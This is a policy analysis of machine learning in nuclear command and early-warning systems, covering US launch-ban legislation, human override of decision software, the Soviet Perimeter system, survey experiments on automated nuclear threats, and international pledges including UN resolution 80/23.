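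Kimball also quoted STRATCOM's commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. This goes further than Cotton's talk of future tools because it confirms that the command already uses machine learning, although it does not connect the software to a particular warning or planning system.

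A hypothetical example shows the limits of formal authority as a safeguard. Suppose a convincing false warning appears once every ten years, officers stop 99 out of 100 of them, and the President orders a launch in response to 5% of the rest. A mistaken launch would then happen about once in 20,000 years. If officers came to trust the software too much and stopped only 90 out of 100, it would happen about once in 2,000 years. The President has the same authority in both cases, and neither case violates any of the proposed launch bans. Better software could also lower the risk by producing fewer false warnings, and the bans wouldn't affect that either.

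The critics are right that a launch ban leaves most of the danger from bad information in place, but that doesn't make the ban useless. If a machine could launch on its own, nobody could stop the false warnings that got past the officers. In the example, the President refuses to launch in 95% of these cases, so a machine that launched automatically would make a mistaken launch 20 times as likely. The real percentage is unknown, and evidence on automation bias suggests that it could fall if Presidents came to trust the software.

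Software that assists with a decision comes close to making it when nobody can realistically reject a wrong answer. Gillibrand's bill comes nearest to addressing this problem in law. It would require each approved high-consequence use to have an identified person, or chain of people, trained in how the software fails and with the "authority and practical ability" to override it. The word "practical" matters because an officer with only four seconds to object, or with no other source of data, could not realistically use that authority.

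The same bill would give that person access to the information needed to understand an output, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Learned models are so hard to explain that this exception could cover most of the software people worry about. A better rule would require access to the original sensor readings or reports, which can nearly always be provided.

Congress could also set a clear boundary before the launch order. For example, it could require that nobody tell the President an attack is credible until a named officer has examined the infrared data separately from the software's score. Inspectors could check the logs for this as easily as they could check who sent a launch order. The summary of Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for a similar change in agreements between countries, to turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

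Under such a rule, officers might miss the deadline in a real attack, and a President who wanted to launch before impact would lose some time. Congress would also be writing detailed instructions for a system that most of its members have never seen. These are good reasons to test the rule in exercises first and to put the technical details in regulations that the Pentagon can update, but they are weaker reasons to have no law on how an attack is judged to be real.

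### Banning something nobody plans to do

The launch ban passed easily through the Senate committee. In June, Slotkin expected the committee to include her proposals in the first draft of its bill, and took this as a sign that the parties agreed. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing", she said, according to Responsible Statecraft. The ban met little resistance because STRATCOM's commanders say they want humans to keep the decision to launch, and no known programme would have to stop.

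This is the main argument that the ban achieves little. A legislator can vote for it without cancelling a contract, upsetting a military service or learning how a warning reaches the President. Congress may then feel that it has dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, even though the likely uses are all in warning and planning. The argument needs a small correction, because automated launch does have some American supporters. In 2019 two defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States should consider an automated response system, but they were writing as individuals and the government did not adopt the proposal.

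Supporters of a law reply that it would also bind future governments. President Trump ended the 2024 framework's human-in-the-loop rule with one signature. A President would need votes in both chambers of Congress to repeal a statute, and the public would hear about it. According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, Slotkin argued that the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic might never have happened if the Pentagon's existing guidelines had already been law.

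It also makes sense to pass the ban before anyone wants to break it. AI is improving quickly, and in ten years an official might argue that a machine would judge an attack better than a frightened President with seven minutes to decide. By then, a funded programme could also exist, with contractors to defend it. An American law would also strengthen the pledges the United States has made with other nuclear-armed states.

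A statute would still be hard to enforce in a crisis. A President might claim that it interfered with the powers of the commander in chief, and no court could rule on the claim while missiles were in the air. The ban would have most of its effect years earlier, during funding and development. The Pentagon would struggle to get money from Congress for a system that was illegal to use, its lawyers could reject the design, and engineers ordered to connect a model to the launch network could cite the law when they refused.

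## What other nuclear states are doing and have promised

An American law would bind only the United States. Eight other countries have nuclear weapons, and a mistake in one country's warning software could start a crisis for the rest. Most of these governments publish little about their NC3, so claims about machine learning abroad depend heavily on inference.

### Evidence from other countries

In a white paper of November 2025, China's government listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is building for its nuclear forces. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites an American report that China is developing warning satellites and several kinds of radar, which would send data to regional command posts. A launch order would probably go straight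 from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, to the missile units.

China has confirmed that it wants a better warning network, but its use of machine learning in that network is only inferred. Saalman states as fact in the summary that China has put AI into radars and early-warning platforms, but in the introduction describes such systems as "thought to incorporate AI". The second wording fits the evidence better, because much of that evidence comes from technical journals, the media and industry.

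Researchers at Chinese military and civilian institutes write about drone swarms, human–machine teams and AI that tracks targets. Saalman notes that American systems feature prominently in their papers, so a paper on AI-assisted tracking may reflect what the researchers have read about the Pentagon. Such a paper is good evidence of interest, but it is evidence of a plan only if an official requirement or a budget supports it.

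Under the command structure that India outlined publicly in 2003, only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Official Indian documents on military AI mostly cover borders, drones and terrorism, and a long defence ministry report on AI from 2022 does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman found signs that India uses AI in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles, but that use does not involve warning or launch decisions.

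Russia has newer radars and satellites than those that raised the alarms of 1983 and 1995, but it reveals little about their software, so any claim that they use machine learning is also an inference.

The same is true of Britain, France and Pakistan. Britain hosts one of the radars in the American warning network, so machine-learning software in that network could affect what British leaders are told. But Britain and France both keep missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after an attack, so they have less need to decide quickly. Pakistan has far less time. A ballistic missile would cover the distance of about 700 km between New Delhi and Islamabad in six or seven minutes, which is too short for a proper discussion even with perfect software.

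### How two warning systems could interact

Suppose two rivals watch each other's forces, and each responds to unusual activity with precautions of its own, such as sending submarines to sea. Let g be the size of each response relative to the activity that prompted it. Then

activity after n responses = initial activity × g^n

If g is 0.8, ten units of unusual activity prompt a response of 8, which prompts one of 6.4, and the crisis fades. If g is 1.2, the same ten units prompt a response of 12, then 14.4, and the eighth response is 43.

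Faster software shortens the eight responses without changing g. If each response takes twelve hours, because analysts have to study pictures and commanders have to meet, leaders have four days to telephone each other. If each takes half an hour, they have four hours. More sensitive software could raise g, because each side would notice small precautions it used to miss.

A false alarm could start the cycle. During one in November 1979, American fighters and the President's airborne command post took off. A Soviet analyst might have learned of the flights only the next day, after the alarm was over. If software had reported them immediately, Soviet commanders would have had to interpret them while the Americans were still unsure whether the alarm was real.

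China's new network could lead it to fire on a false report of a launch, a danger that a country without the means to detect launches does not face. Two Chinese scholars, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, described another danger in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University. As Saalman summarises it, AI could be destabilising even without finding every mobile missile launcher, if it made a government doubt that enough of its launchers would survive for it to retaliate. Its leaders would then feel pressure to strike first, and would have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

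The same two scholars also thought AI could help where rivals distrust each other and have to guess at intentions, because better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information. Another Chinese academic argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgements. In the formula, software that correctly recognises an exercise lowers g, because the other side no longer responds to the exercise.

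Each country also benefits when its rival's warning improves, so an American President has good reason to want Russian and Chinese officers to have accurate radars. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two rivals has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 1 in 500. If only one country makes its system ten times safer, that chance falls to about 1 in 900, but if both do, it falls to about 1 in 5,000.

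The case for better warning is much stronger for launch detection than for forecasts of intentions, which nobody can test on real attacks. It also depends on governments using the time they save to check warnings, and they could just as easily shorten their procedures instead. Advance notice of exercises and rocket launches would lower g without new software if it reached the warning crews, which it did not in Russia in 1995.

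### Perimeter

The best-known example of automation in nuclear command is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone had to switch the system on.
2. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
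4. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

These are hand-written rules, simple enough for a single line of code, and nothing in the description involves learning from data. A trained model could in principle help with the second step, for example by telling an explosion from an earthquake, but the design Schwartz and Horowitz describe doesn't include one.

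Perimeter was only partly automatic. The system determined who had the authority to launch, but a person in the bunker still had to give the order. In practice, an official who had just learned that a nuclear weapon had exploded and that the leaders were probably dead would have had no one to consult and little reason to refuse.

Perimeter required an explosion on the ground, so the false alarms caused by sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995 could not have triggered it. It also gave leaders less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, because they knew their forces would retaliate even if they were killed. But a single explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could have met both of the system's conditions at once by setting off the sensors and cutting the link to the leadership.

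### Threats backed by an automated launch

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call Perimeter fundamentally defensive, but worry that a government could use a fully automatic system to support aggression. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows they must swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer could make a nuclear threat more believable by giving up the ability to back down.

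Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions, people would carry out the threat, and in others, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In both cases, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

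The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that people would carry out.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did they think nuclear use more likely if NATO crossed Putin's line? | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Were they less willing to cross it? | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, slightly |
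| Did they think accidental use more likely? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The first survey gave the clearest results. In it, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it wasn't. But the survey included a sentence emphasising that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys to make the test harder.

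The politicians' results are the most relevant to policy, and they are mixed. The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but automation made them slightly less willing to cross the line, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The researchers write in their 2026 article that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This overstates the results of the three experiments, since each of those effects was missing from one of them.

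Whether a threat was explicit mattered more consistently than whether it was automated. In the first survey, 35% of respondents given the vague warning thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% of those given an explicit threat, automated or not. Explicit threats also had a drawback for the country making them, because they increased support in Britain for military spending.

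The experiments covered one country and one imaginary crisis, and a real cabinet would have advisers, allies and classified intelligence. The confirmation by intelligence agencies also removed a major difficulty, because an override hidden in a launch computer is hard to see. Without that confirmation, NATO leaders might reasonably assume that Putin could still stop the launch, and the threat would lose much of its advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the effect, and they do not recommend that any country build an automated system.

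### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge by nuclear-armed states, and they repeated it together at the UN on 31 October 2025. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, commits them to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Like President Biden's 2022 review, the pledge covers warning and advice but leaves "critical" undefined. The Trump administration joined the 2025 statement, so the wording has had the support of both Biden's and Trump's administrations. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ended a domestic framework with similar wording but did not in itself withdraw the pledge.

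On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" without mentioning warning or advice. A year later, in its white paper on arms control, China returned to an older and vaguer promise to keep "relevant weapons systems" under human control. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position could change. It might also mean little, because a general white paper need not repeat every earlier statement, and China did not disown the agreement with Biden.

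| Commitment | Who made it | Launch decision | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge, repeated in 2025 | United States, Britain, France | Covered | Covered where "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | Covered | Not mentioned |
| White paper, 2025 | China | Covered if nuclear weapons are "relevant" | Unclear |
| Statement at the UN, 2025 | India | Covered | Not covered |
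| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Covered | Covered |

Whether Russia's Perimeter system would comply with these pledges depends on their wording. It could arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a person in the bunker decides whether to launch, but it would probably violate the American, British and French pledge, because a machine alone judges that an attack has happened and that the leaders are dead. The UN resolution cites pledges by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia.

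### The UN vote and the objections

Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including any that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Mexico's delegate stressed that the text would create no new mechanism and need no extra budget, according to a transcript of the *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

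The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

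The American, British and French governments objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection is partly fair, because the resolution mentions benefits for verifying disarmament but not for making warning more accurate. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But the three governments had already promised much of what the resolution demanded, so the omission seems a weak reason to vote against it rather than abstain.

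The United States may have had a wider objection. On the same day, it opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general. Its delegation warned that this resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France did not vote against the general resolution.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the other objections. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks from AI beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how countries run their systems and what they disclose. A small nuclear power that fears a first strike has more to lose from describing its command system in public than a larger one does.

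India explained its abstention at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. This is the clearest official sign of Indian interest in using AI in NC3, but it is not a plan. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the drafters had made the text much less ambitious to win over nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

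### Checking the promises, and talks in 2026

None of these commitments includes a way to verify it. States can count missile silos from satellite images, but they cannot see what software runs inside a bunker. An inspector in a warning centre could check whether an officer has to approve each report, but engineers could change the software as soon as the inspector left. The inspector might also learn which areas the sensors cannot cover.

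Governments could still make their promises more informative by publishing which steps require a person, such as judging that a missile report is credible, and what that person must examine first. The resolution asks nuclear-armed states to report voluntarily on such measures. Rivals couldn't confirm that a published procedure was real, but they would notice if a government later dropped a step from it, as Saalman noticed the change in China's wording.

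Formal talks in 2026 made more progress on conventional weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, although Russia's opposition weakened the agreement. Those rules would not cover nuclear warning or advice. Resolution 80/23 put AI in NC3 on the General Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026, but it is not legally binding. The governments that would have to change or describe their systems declined to support it.
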